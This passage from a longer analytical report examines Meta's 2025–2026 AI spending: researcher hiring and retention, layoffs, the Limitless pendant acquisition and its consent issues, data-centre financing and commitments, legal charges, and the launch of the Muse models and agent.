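Two of the new researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, Wired reported. The Financial Times reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI too within days of arriving, and had signed the paperwork, before Meta made him chief scientist. Zuckerberg said that Zhao had been the lead scientist from the first day and that Meta had only made the role official. By the end of August, Field (2025) had asked in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* whether Zuckerberg could keep the people he had recruited.

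A few early exits among more than 50 hires are weak evidence of failure. Someone who leaves after three weeks has probably been paid very little, so these departures also cost Meta little. Zhao's case is more informative, if the report is right, because it suggests that he chose where to work based on authority over the research as well as money.

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL. The division had around 3,000 people that year, so it lost between a sixth and a fifth of its staff. Meta cut jobs in FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not in TBD Lab, where it was still recruiting. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

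Meta laid off 600 people three months after offering one researcher $250 million, acting on Wang's advice from the spring to put quality before numbers. The risk is that the people who left knew things the newcomers didn't, such as how Meta's own training systems worked and why earlier models had gone wrong.

LeCun left in November to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He had founded FAIR, which the new structure made one of four groups, with no control over the main models. His departure ended the disagreement over large language models, but Meta lost its best-known scientist and much of its claim to support open-ended research.

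The largest cut, in May 2026, was company-wide and affected about 8,000 employees by Meta's count, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance in the second quarter, an average of about $147,000 per person. The total was less than the value of five pay packages of the size reported for Deitke.

Meta's published headcount was 75,472 at the end of June 2026, only 1% lower than a year earlier, because it still included most of the 8,000 employees cut. Without them, it would have been about 67,500.

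### What the people cost

Meta does not report its AI researchers' pay separately. The closest figure it reports is research and development expense, which rose from $43.9 billion in 2024 to $57.4 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $21.7 billion, two thirds more than a year earlier, and its share of revenue had risen from 27% to 36%.

That increase doesn't isolate the cost of hiring, because research and development expense includes computing as well as people, and in the second quarter of 2026 it probably also included much of the severance. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the finance chief, attributed the growth in Meta's total costs mainly to employee pay, infrastructure, legal costs and payments for other companies' AI models.

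Share-based compensation, the cost of paying employees in shares, is a better guide because shares make up most of the large packages. It rose from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025. Comparing second quarters shows more, because the earlier one ended just as most of the recruits were arriving.

| | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development expense | $12.9 billion | $21.7 billion | +67% |
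| Share-based compensation | $4.8 billion | $7.7 billion | +58% |
| Share-based compensation per employee | About $64,000 | About $101,000 | About +60% |

Li said that, apart from severance, pay had grown because of technical hires over the past year, "particularly AI talent". Meta (2025) had warned investors in October 2025 that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure.

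The famous offers explain little of the $2.8 billion rise in share-based compensation between the two quarters. If Meta had given 50 recruits the full $250 million each, which it almost certainly did not, the cost spread evenly over four years would be $3.1 billion a year, or about $780 million a quarter. That is only about 28% of the increase. The rest must come from a much larger group of people, some of them new engineers with smaller packages and others existing staff whose pay Meta had to raise. Meta had helped to create a market in which competitors could call any good researcher with an enormous offer, which also made it more expensive for companies to keep the researchers they had.

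Paying employees in shares also uses cash, because Meta withholds some of the shares when they vest and pays the employee's tax on them. Meta spent $18.4 billion on this in 2025, up from $13.8 billion the year before. The 2025 figure is more than Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI, although it covers employees across the whole company.

Costs rose even faster in the third quarter of 2026, to $51.6 billion from $30.7 billion a year earlier, and operating profit fell by 37%, according to Meta (2026). Meta also had billions of dollars in legal settlements to pay, as Gerut (2026) explains in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, so it would be a mistake to blame the researchers for these results.

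### How many stayed?

Meta has not published how many of its 2025 recruits remained by late 2026, and there seems to be no reliable outside count. Wang still led MSL in November 2026. The clearest departure is Tulloch's. In September 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was leaving after less than a year, citing a person briefed on the matter. Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse agent and a new family of models. Albergotti could not establish why Tulloch left or what he would do next.

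Tulloch probably gave up a lot of money by leaving. If his shares were spread evenly over the six years in the reported offer, he would have received less than a sixth of them. But he finished the work before he left, so Meta got at least part of what it hired him for.

Meta's accounts offer weak evidence that most of the others had not left by the summer. A company stops recording the cost of a departing employee's unearned shares, so a mass exit would tend to reduce share-based compensation. Meta's rose by 27% between the first and second quarters of 2026. But new hires or annual share awards could easily offset the effect of a few dozen departures, and the figure only covers the period to the end of June, before Tulloch left.

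In December 2026, researchers who joined in July 2025 on a four-year schedule would still have had nearly two thirds of their shares left to receive. That is a strong reason to stay, but a determined rival can offer to replace the shares they would lose by leaving, as Meta could when it was recruiting.

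## Limitless and the smaller startup purchases

Meta also gained staff in 2025 by buying small companies. On 5 December, a few weeks before the Manus deal, it announced that it had bought Limitless, a Denver startup whose clip-on pendant recorded its wearer's conversations. Limitless stopped selling the pendant the same day.

### From Rewind to the Pendant

Limitless's first product was Rewind, a program that recorded everything a person did on their computer. It turned the recordings into a database that the person could question through a chatbot, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest acquisition suggests hardware plans beyond glasses and headsets*. Someone who had forgotten where they saw a good price for a boiler a month earlier could ask Rewind to find it.

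The company, at first also called Rewind, moved into hardware in 2024 with the $99 Pendant, which did the same thing for speech. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires Sam Altman-backed AI wearable startup Limitless* (2025) describes it as a Bluetooth microphone 1.25 inches wide that hangs round the wearer's neck or attaches to a shirt with a magnetic clasp. Limitless had raised $33 million, some of it from Sam Altman, whose researchers Meta had spent the summer trying to hire.

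### How a day's speech becomes searchable

Suppose an architect wears a recording pendant to a meeting with a client and then to lunch with a friend. The pendant sends the audio of both conversations to an app on the architect's phone. Speech recognition software, usually on the company's servers, turns it into text and notes the time of each sentence. Other software compares the voices to work out who said what. The architect may have to tell it once that "Speaker 2" is the client.

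A language model then summarises the transcript and may list what the architect promised to do. According to TechInformed, Limitless's customers mainly got searchable summaries and transcripts. In Engadget's view, recording devices became common AI wearables because they depend on transcribing and summarising, which AI models do moderately well.

Answering questions about older conversations is harder because there is so much text. Four hours of talk a day at 150 words a minute is 36,000 words, or roughly 48,000 tokens. After three or four days, the transcripts would reach the length at which Manus's engineers saw most models perform worse.

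So the assistant has to search before it answers. A common method is to cut the transcripts into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. If the architect asks what the client wanted for the kitchen floor, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives only those to the language model. The search can find a remark about "those grey tiles" even if the client never said "floor".

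Mistakes carry through all of these steps. If the client says "fifteen thousand" and the software transcribes it as "fifty thousand", the summary will contain the wrong budget, and so will any later answer about the budget. The model that writes the answers normally receives only the text, so it can't detect the error.

### Other people's consent

The architect chose to wear the device, but the client and the friend did not choose to be recorded. According to Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless*, Limitless's terms required customers to notify anyone they recorded and get their consent. A customer can easily ask a client at the start of a meeting, but is unlikely to ask the waiter and everyone at the next table. The legal risk depends on the place. In many American states, only one participant has to agree to a recording, while California and some others require everyone in a private conversation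 to agree.

Sacra considers this awkwardness one of the Pendant's weaknesses, and compares it with changes in products that record video calls. Older ones send a visible bot into the call. A newer one, Granola, captures the sound from the user's own computer, so no bot appears, and Sacra reports that this approach is winning. But it is less awkward largely because the other people are less likely to notice the recording, which makes the consent problem worse.

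Making speech searchable creates a privacy problem that an ordinary tape recorder doesn't. If a friend mentions an illness to an architect at lunch, the architect might forget it within a week, but anyone with access to the account holding the recording could find it years later by typing the friend's name. The friend may have been happy to let the architect take notes without considering this possibility.

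The recordings can also pass to a new owner, as they did when Meta bought Limitless. Customers had to accept a new privacy policy and terms to keep using the service, and they could export or delete their data. The people they had recorded did not get these choices, though someone who agreed to be recorded by a small startup's device might have refused if Meta had owned the company.

### What happened to the customers

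Neither company disclosed the price. In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, Dan Siroker, Limitless's co-founder and chief executive, told customers that the team was joining Meta to help build AI wearables. Reality Labs handles Meta's wearables, so the staff probably went there rather than to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Siroker's notice also set out what would happen to each product:

| Product or place | What changed |
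|---|---|
| Pendant | No sales after 5 December 2025; support for existing customers through 2026, with the Unlimited Plan free |
| Desktop and web apps | No new recordings; old meetings available through 2026 |
| Rewind | No screen or audio capture from 19 December 2025 |
| Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom | Service ended on 5 December 2025; Limitless would delete accounts and data after 19 December |

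This was a fairly good deal for a customer in Denver, at least for a year, but a customer in Berlin lost the service on the day of the announcement and had two weeks to save any transcripts. The notice did not offer a refund or explain why Limitless was leaving those places. Several of them have strict rules on personal data, and one guess is that Meta may not have wanted to be responsible for recordings of people who had never agreed to be recorded.

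In early December 2026, the promise of support had less than four weeks left to run.

### Did Limitless go into the Muse Charm?

Sacra took the purchase as a sign that AI pendants were finished as separate products, and expected glasses, earbuds, watches and phones to take over their functions. Less than ten months later, on 23 September 2026, Zuckerberg presented a new palm-sized device on stage, the Muse Charm. It is meant to let people use Muse, Meta's AI agent, without a phone. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, compares it to a Tamagotchi, the 1990s digital pet.

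The Charm went on sale in the first week of December for $299. Meta sells it in its shops and through Muse, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). It has a two-inch touchscreen, two cameras, a fingerprint sensor and a battery that lasts up to 24 hours. It also has its own 5G connection, so it needs a phone only for setup. The first year of mobile service is free, but Meta had not listed a price for later years, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026).

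In Meta's example, the owner asks Muse to watch the price of a flight to Rome. When the price drops, the Charm shows the new fare and offers to book the flight. The agent needs the owner's approval before it buys anything.

The Charm can also take notes in meetings, which is its most Pendant-like feature, but the Pendant was designed to record throughout the day. Meta says the Charm's microphone and cameras are not always on and that it will not start recording by itself (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push*). That removes some of the consent problem, since the owner has to decide to record a meeting and can ask the others first. Meta has not said how long it keeps the audio.

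No public evidence links Limitless to the Charm. Bloomberg credited the device to Meta's Superintelligence group and to the company's new design lab, led by the former Apple designer Alan Dye. According to Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), Dye's colleague Billy Sorrentino runs the small studio that designed it, and the studio's first recruits did not start until February 2026. The Charm grew out of a 3D-printed experiment there and became a product in under a year.

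Better evidence connects Limitless to a different device, an AI pendant. In May 2026 The Information reported on a memo in which Alex Himel, Meta's head of wearables, set out plans for the pendant. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI pendant* describes it as building on the Limitless purchase. The Decoder's *Meta's leaked memo reveals AI pendant, supersensing glasses, and enterprise wearables strategy* covers the same memo but mentions Limitless only as background, so the connection may be The Next Web's own inference.

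Himel's pendant was due to start internal testing in spring 2027, months after the Charm reached shops. The two seem more likely to be separate projects from different parts of Meta than a single pendant rushed out early under a new name. If Limitless's engineers joined the wearables group, they are probably working on the pendant, which nobody outside Meta has seen. Some of them may still have helped with the Charm's note-taking, but the feature is weak evidence of that because many companies sell software that transcribes meetings.

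It is also unclear whether either device will sell. Humane launched its AI Pin in 2024 to terrible reviews, and within about a year HP had bought its assets for $116 million. Friend spent more than $1 million on subway advertisements for its pendant and struggled to find users. Meta starts from a stronger position than either company, since it sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025 and Muse has more than ten million monthly users. Its competitors include Amazon, which bought Bee, another maker of AI wearables, in July 2025, and OpenAI, which paid $6.5 billion for io Products, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

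### Two voice companies and a chip designer

Meta's other small purchases of 2025 got much less attention. In July it bought PlayAI, which sold software for generating realistic voices. Bloomberg, citing an internal memo, reported that the whole team would join Meta, which wanted the technology for its chatbot, AI characters and wearables. PlayAI later closed its service to outside customers.

Meta bought WaveForms in August, according to The Information. The startup was less than a year old and was trying to make AI that recognises and responds to emotion in a person's voice. Co-founder Alexis Conneau had worked on GPT-4o's voice features at OpenAI. WaveForms had no established product, so the purchase was close to a pure acqui-hire, although Meta also got whatever the company had built.

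Reuters reported at the end of September that Meta was buying Rivos, which designed AI chips based on RISC-V, a free standard for the basic instructions a processor can run. Meta already designed some of its own chips to depend less on Nvidia, and Rivos offered a team of experienced chip engineers. Rivos had not yet brought a chip to market, so here too Meta had hardly any product to discontinue.

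Meta did not publish a price for any of the three, but its accounts give a rough upper limit. It spent $4.2 billion in cash on whole businesses in 2025. If that included the full $2.5 billion for Manus, about $1.7 billion remains for Limitless, PlayAI, WaveForms, Rivos and any other purchases. Most of that probably went on Rivos, which had reportedly been seeking funding at a valuation of about $2 billion. If Meta still owed part of the Manus price at the end of the year, the others could have cost more.

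### Why Manus was different

Meta kept selling Manus's service, as it had promised. It had good reason to treat Manus differently from Limitless or PlayAI, because Manus already had a fast-growing subscription business. Limitless's engineers were more useful to Meta working on its own hardware, and keeping the Pendant on sale would have meant manufacturing a device that Meta might soon want to replace and taking responsibility for more recordings of strangers.

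It also made Manus much easier to give back. When China ordered that deal reversed, Manus still had its own product and subscribers, and its founders were still in charge. Limitless would have been harder to restore because by then its pendant had been off sale for months, its Rewind app no longer recorded anything, and it had no customers left in seven of its markets.

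## Data centres: where most of the money went

Meta (2026) reported in January that its capital expenditure for 2025 was $72.2 billion. That was almost four times what it spent that year on Scale AI, Manus and every other company it bought combined. Only part of the $72.2 billion went to AI, because Meta's data centres also run its feeds and ads, but Meta doesn't publish a separate figure for AI.

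### From $39 billion to $140 billion

Meta's capital expenditure nearly doubled in 2025, and the company expects it to nearly double again in 2026. Free cash flow is the cash left from Meta's operations after this spending.

| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $91.3 billion | $39.2 billion | $52.1 billion |
| 2025 | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | $43.6 billion |
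| First quarter 2026 | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The last row uses the capital expenditure and free cash flow in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Together, these figures imply the cash from operations, which hardly changed during 2026, so the fall in free cash flow came almost entirely from higher capital expenditure.

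Meta planned to spend more in 2026 than analysts had expected. *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), published in October, gives an analysts' forecast of $97 billion for 2026. (The article calls this "expenses", but it must mean capital expenditure, since Meta's total expenses were already higher.) Meta's first forecast, in January, was $115 billion to $135 billion. In April Meta (2026) raised it to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Meta (2026) then raised the bottom of the range to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October.

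Meta may still miss that range. It spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. Its third-quarter spending was already below the $41 billion that analysts had forecast, a figure reported in The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

### Manus in days of spending

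Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025, or about $198 million a day. The reported $2.5 billion price of Manus was 3.5% of that total, or just under 13 days of spending. By the third quarter of 2026, Meta was spending about $379 million a day, making all of the purchases smaller relative to its capital spending.

| Purchase | Reported price | Share of 2025 capital expenditure | Time at the 2025 rate | Time at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 |
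|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | $2.5 billion | 3.5% | 13 days | 7 days |
| Manus with retention pool | $3 billion | 4.2% | 15 days | 8 days |
| 49% of Scale AI | $14.3 billion | 19.8% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Matt Deitke's pay package | $250 million | 0.3% | 30 hours | 16 hours |

Meta raised the bottom of its spending forecast by $5 billion in July and by another $5 billion in October. Each increase was twice the price of Manus. I doubt that price was ever a serious obstacle for a company with this budget. The Scale AI deal was large even relative to that budget.

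### What an agent needs from a data centre

An AI company uses computing capacity to train a model and then to run it for users. On Meta's July 2026 call with investors, Zuckerberg said that a substantial amount of the company's capacity goes to training. Meta trains a small model, studies what it can do, and then trains a larger one, which needs more machines. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it.

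The cost of running a model grows with use, and agents use it heavily. A chatbot might read 2,000 tokens to answer a question. An agent like Manus takes about 50 steps to complete a task, and at each step it sends the model the whole record of its work so far. If the record grows by 2,000 tokens a step, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. The total is 2.55 million tokens, 1,275 times as many as the chatbot reads.

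Caching avoids most of this work, because the model has already processed all but the latest 2,000 tokens at each step. But even with a perfect cache, the model must process 100,000 new tokens per task, 50 times the chatbot's figure.

Zuckerberg expects billions of people to have an agent that works for them around the clock. If a billion people each gave an agent one such task a day, the models would have to process 100 trillion new tokens daily. Manus had processed 147 trillion in total when Meta bought it, and that figure probably includes cached text. Meta plans to use smaller, cheaper models for most requests, which would reduce the cost per token but not the number of steps.

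Meta's current agent, Muse, has a little over ten million users, so the same calculation gives only about 1 trillion tokens a day. Meta is building mostly for demand it hopes to have, but it has other uses for the machines in the meantime. It now runs a language model on every public post and short video on Instagram to help decide who should see each one. Susan Li, the finance chief, said on the July call that even the existing business could profitably use more capacity than Meta could get.

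### The Louisiana venture

Meta also builds with other investors' money. The best-known example is Hyperion, a very large data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta began the project alone, then in October 2025 moved it into a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%.

Development will cost about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and long-lived equipment such as power and cooling, but not the servers. If each side pays according to its share, Meta will pay $5.4 billion and the funds will pay $21.6 billion. The venture will rent the campus to Meta under leases that start in 2029 and have a first term of four years, which Meta can extend.

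The lease lasts only four years, but the building should last for decades. Investors would normally worry that Meta might leave in 2033 and that nobody else would want a campus designed for it, so Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value. If Meta leaves in roughly the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than a set amount, it pays the venture the difference, up to a cap.

For example, suppose the guaranteed value in 2033 is $20 billion (an invented figure) and Meta decides not to renew. If the campus is worth $22 billion, Meta owes nothing. If it is worth only $13 billion, Meta owes $7 billion, provided the cap is at least that high.

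The arrangement keeps most of the project off Meta's balance sheet:

| | On Meta's balance sheet? | Who bears the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The campus and the venture's debts | No, only Meta's 20% stake | Mostly the outside investors, but Meta's guarantee protects them |
| Rent for the first four years | Only from 2029 | Meta |
| Rent after an extension | Only once Meta is reasonably certain to extend | Meta, if it stays |
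| The guarantee | Only if Meta will probably have to pay | Meta, up to the cap |
| Servers | Yes | Meta |

The arrangement lets Meta leave after four years if it no longer needs the campus, and the outside investors would bear any loss beyond the cap. But the guarantee costs Meta the most when data centres have lost much of their value, which is also when Meta would be most likely to want to leave.

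The venture also makes Meta's free cash flow look better than it would if Meta built the campus alone, because the $21.6 billion from the funds isn't counted in Meta's capital expenditure. Meta will instead pay rent for the buildings, mostly after 2029.

Meta's accounts show a small version of the same effect. In 2025 Meta spent $2.4 billion on assets it was holding for sale, which it doesn't count as capital expenditure, and in the fourth quarter it received $2.6 billion that it recorded as a "Venture distribution". Meta doesn't name the venture in its accounts, but the timing fits Louisiana. If so, Meta recovered roughly what it had spent on work it was about to hand over.

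Meta was not short of money when it made this deal, and it ended 2025 with $81.6 billion in cash and securities. Li has described such partnerships as a way to supplement the cash that Meta's business generates. In July 2026 Meta announced another, with BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

### $825 billion of commitments

A lease stays off the balance sheet until it begins, but companies have to disclose large ones in the notes to their accounts. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun at the end of March 2026, mostly for data centres. The leases start between 2026 and 2036 and run for up to 30 years.

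Meta had a further $237.67 billion of contracts it could not cancel. These were mainly for computing capacity from cloud companies, servers, network equipment and data centres, with some for making headsets and glasses. About $42 billion was due in the rest of 2026 and $48 billion in 2027. In April, Meta signed contracts worth roughly another $24 billion.

Both totals nearly doubled in the next six months:

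| End of | Leases not yet begun | Contractual commitments |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $279 billion | $349.3 billion |
| September 2026 | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion |

The June figures come from btw.media, a technology news site, and the September ones from *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The Chinese report gives a total of about $825 billion, slightly more than the sum of the two September figures. The difference matches the $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may have to buy over five years if the provider can't sell it to anyone else. The report also gives a July total of about $700 billion, well above the sum of the June figures. Contracts signed after the end of June might explain the gap.

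The $825 billion total is about four times Meta's 2025 revenue and roughly ten times its long-term debt. Larry McDonald, a Wall Street strategist cited by 金融界, says Meta's off-balance-sheet financing grew from about $35 billion to about $600 billion. "Financing" is a slightly misleading word for all of this, because an agreement to buy electricity or glasses isn't a loan. Much of the $825 billion will appear as ordinary capital expenditure when the servers arrive, so adding it to Meta's spending forecasts would count some of the money twice.

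The commitments still reduce Meta's freedom to change course. In July, Li said that Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027, while for 2028 and beyond it was mainly securing land and power and would decide on chips later. That sensibly limits the risk, because chips are expensive and go out of date quickly. But the payments due in 2027 rose from $81.7 billion to $121.4 billion in the three months to the end of September, so Meta has already decided much of what it will spend next year.

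A long lease can also commit Meta to a building that doesn't suit its needs. btw.media points out that newer servers may need more power and cooling than a data centre designed several years earlier can provide, and that grid connections and transformers can arrive late. Meta doesn't disclose how well its contracts protect it against such delays.

### Where the cash comes from

To keep up with these bills, Meta stopped buying back its own shares and borrowed money. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in the first three quarters of 2025, then nothing through the first half of 2026. It borrowed about $30 billion late in 2025 and another $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Because of the borrowing, its cash and securities rose to $90.3 billion at the end of June.

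Meta may next raise money by selling a new kind of share. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) describes a non-voting Class C share, which Meta plans to create on 19 January 2027. Every shareholder will get one for each share they already own. This raises no money, since it only divides the company into more shares. Afterwards, Meta can sell new Class C shares to investors or use them to pay staff.

*Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for its AI buildout. That would cover about eight months of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) says that Meta could also use the nonvoting shares to buy companies and recruit AI researchers without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Each of these uses would leave other shareholders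 with a smaller share of Meta's profits.

Even without the new Class C shares, Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority of the votes, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). The more pressing threat to his control was a proposed Californian tax on billionaires' wealth, which might have forced him to sell shares. He can now pay such a tax by selling Class C shares, which carry no votes. AI spending is one reason for the change, but probably not the only one. Zuckerberg's holding companies approved the change themselves, with 56.1% of the votes.

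### What the lawsuits cost

Meta's operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter of 2026, to $13.0 billion, because of a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American states over social media and teenagers' mental health, not because of AI. Without that charge, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

The operating margin (profit as a share of revenue) fell from 40% to 20%. Without the settlement it would have been 35%, so the settlement accounts for about three quarters of the drop. The remaining five points come from other costs, which grew by 36% while revenue grew by 26%. AI is a large part of those costs, through servers, electricity, cloud capacity and researchers' pay.

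Free cash flow, by contrast, turned negative mainly because of the $34.9 billion of capital expenditure. Meta will pay the states up to $18 billion over ten years, so it had probably paid little of that by the end of September.

Because of the settlement, Meta will probably just miss its January forecast that operating profit would be higher in 2026 than in 2025, when it was $83.3 billion. 杨 (2026), in *Meta大涨！Q3营收超预期，上调AI资本开支，拟发行无投票权新股*, gives Meta's latest forecast of total expenses for 2026 as $175 billion to $179 billion. Combined with its revenue forecast, that implies an operating profit of about $76 billion to $83 billion. Without the $12.3 billion of legal charges in the second and third quarters, profit would have been comfortably higher than in 2025, despite Meta's spending on AI.

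More legal costs may follow. On the day Meta released its October results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in a privacy case. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, the penalty will be ten times the price of Manus, or about two months of capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate.

### Does it pay?

Investors have changed their minds about this spending. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 when it warned that costs would rise faster in 2026. A year later it reported its first negative free cash flow since going public, and the shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading. Analysts had expected minus $9.4 billion, according to 杨, so minus $2.1 billion was good news. The shares had also gained nearly 20% in the month after Muse appeared. Some of the rise after the results may have come from Meta spending less than expected, so it doesn't necessarily mean that investors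 want Meta to spend more.

Advertising provides the best evidence that the machines are earning back their cost. Ad revenue in the third quarter was $63.1 billion, $13.0 billion more than a year earlier. On the July call, Li credited improved AI models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want).

If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 and spreads the cost over five and a half years, as it does for most of its servers, it has to recover about $25 billion a year. This rough figure overstates the yearly cost of buildings, which last longer than servers, but leaves out electricity, staff and interest. The growth in ad revenue is worth about $52 billion a year, so the new machines would have to produce about half of it. Meta would also need a similar gain from whatever it spends in 2027.

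That is possible, but revenue growth gives little sign of it so far. Revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as a year earlier, when capital expenditure was little more than half as high. But 26% is harder for a bigger company to achieve, and many of the data centres Meta is paying for are not yet in use.

Meta's reported profits so far reflect only a small part of the cost. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital projects but recorded only $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation, the share of the cost of past purchases charged to that quarter. This charge was 46% higher than a year earlier, and it will probably keep rising as Meta brings new data centres and servers into use.

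New products might cover some of the gap. 杨 cites an estimate by the investment bank Truist Securities that Muse could add about $28.5 billion in revenue by 2030. Even if that is right, most of the machines Meta bought in 2026 will be near the end of their useful lives by then.

Meta's other answer is that it can sell capacity it doesn't need. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was getting many offers for its computing capacity, at well above what it had paid. He preferred to keep most of it because he expected higher profit margins from selling AI services than from renting out machines. The offers are good evidence that Meta had not overbuilt by mid-2026, when nobody in the industry could get enough capacity.

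They are much weaker protection against a slump. Technology companies are expected to spend about $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to S&P Global figures reported by Gerut. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta's competitors will have spare machines to rent out too, and the price will fall just when Meta most needs to rent out its own. Meta would still owe rent on its leased data centres and might also have to pay out on its Louisiana guarantee.

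## Muse: the agent and models Meta built itself

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg set up the division. In September, a week after Manus became independent again, MSL released Muse, a personal AI agent. In October it released Muse Wonder, the first MSL model that Meta called a frontier model.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it at first | What it replaced |
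|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | People using Meta AI, and selected developers | Llama 4, as the model behind Meta AI |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | People using Meta AI, and outside developers | The first Muse Spark |
| 8 September | Muse agent | Adults in the United States | No earlier Meta agent, but it does much of what Meta had wanted Manus to do |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Developers and Muse Code subscribers for Wonder, subscribers only for Wonder Full | Muse Spark 1.3, as Meta's most capable model |

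### From Llama to Muse Spark

MSL built Muse Spark by spending nine months rebuilding its training methods, including the design of the model and the selection of data, rather than by improving Llama 4. Meta claimed that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation, according to Fortune (2026). Maverick was an easy model to match, since it was a year old and Meta had been unhappy with the Llama 4 family. But a saving of that size would be worth a great deal to a company spending tens of billions of dollars on servers.

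Meta called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it must confirm that its methods work on each model before training a bigger one. Meta seems to have learned this from Behemoth, the flagship model it never released.

Muse Spark was also proprietary. Developers who had built products on Llama could not download it, and at first only a few could use it. When VentureBeat asked whether Meta had stopped developing Llama, a spokesperson said only that the current models would remain available. In August Meta did release Muse Glimmer, a free model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta seems to have settled on giving away small models and selling access to its best ones, which makes sense for a company that wants a new source of revenue.

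Those sales began with version 1.1 in July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes an interface that lets outside developers build the model into their own software and connect it to tools. Meta was now selling the kind of service that Manus had been buying from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that, by Meta's own account, the model beat Google's latest Gemini on coding and reasoning but was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic, beating only their older models and only in some areas.

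Zuckerberg emphasised the low price instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, estimated that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task in its Intelligence Index, a score that combines several tests. Among models at least as capable, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper, at $0.21. Muse Spark used more tokens than several higher-scoring models, so its advantage came from Meta's low price per token. Meta could afford to sell the model at a loss, so the price may not reflect what it costs to run.

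The firm also found that the model's hallucination rate on factual questions fell from 73% to 38%. The model did not get noticeably more questions right, but it mostly declined to answer instead of making something up when it lacked the answer. This is an improvement for an agent, since inventing a return policy does more harm than admitting that it couldn't find one.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, six days before the agent. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Alexandr Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models" and said its improvements would help with personal agents.

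### How the Muse agent works

Muse is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). They can talk to it in its own app, on its website or in WhatsApp. The basic version is free, and more capable versions cost $20 or $100 a month. People downloaded the app 2.5 million times in about two weeks, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps, as Witman reported. OpenAI announced a rival called Dots before the end of the month.

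Suppose a parent asks Muse to buy a child's bicycle for less than $200 and have it delivered by Saturday. Muse may already have the child's height in memory, because it retains details a person has mentioned only once. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner party invitations. The parent can tell it to forget specific things.

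Muse then looks for a bicycle, using a browser on a virtual computer in the cloud. Manus started a new virtual computer for every task, whereas Muse keeps one for each person, which holds both the agent and that person's data. The parent therefore has to connect an email account or a shop only once, but a serious mistake or a break-in could affect everything the parent has connected.

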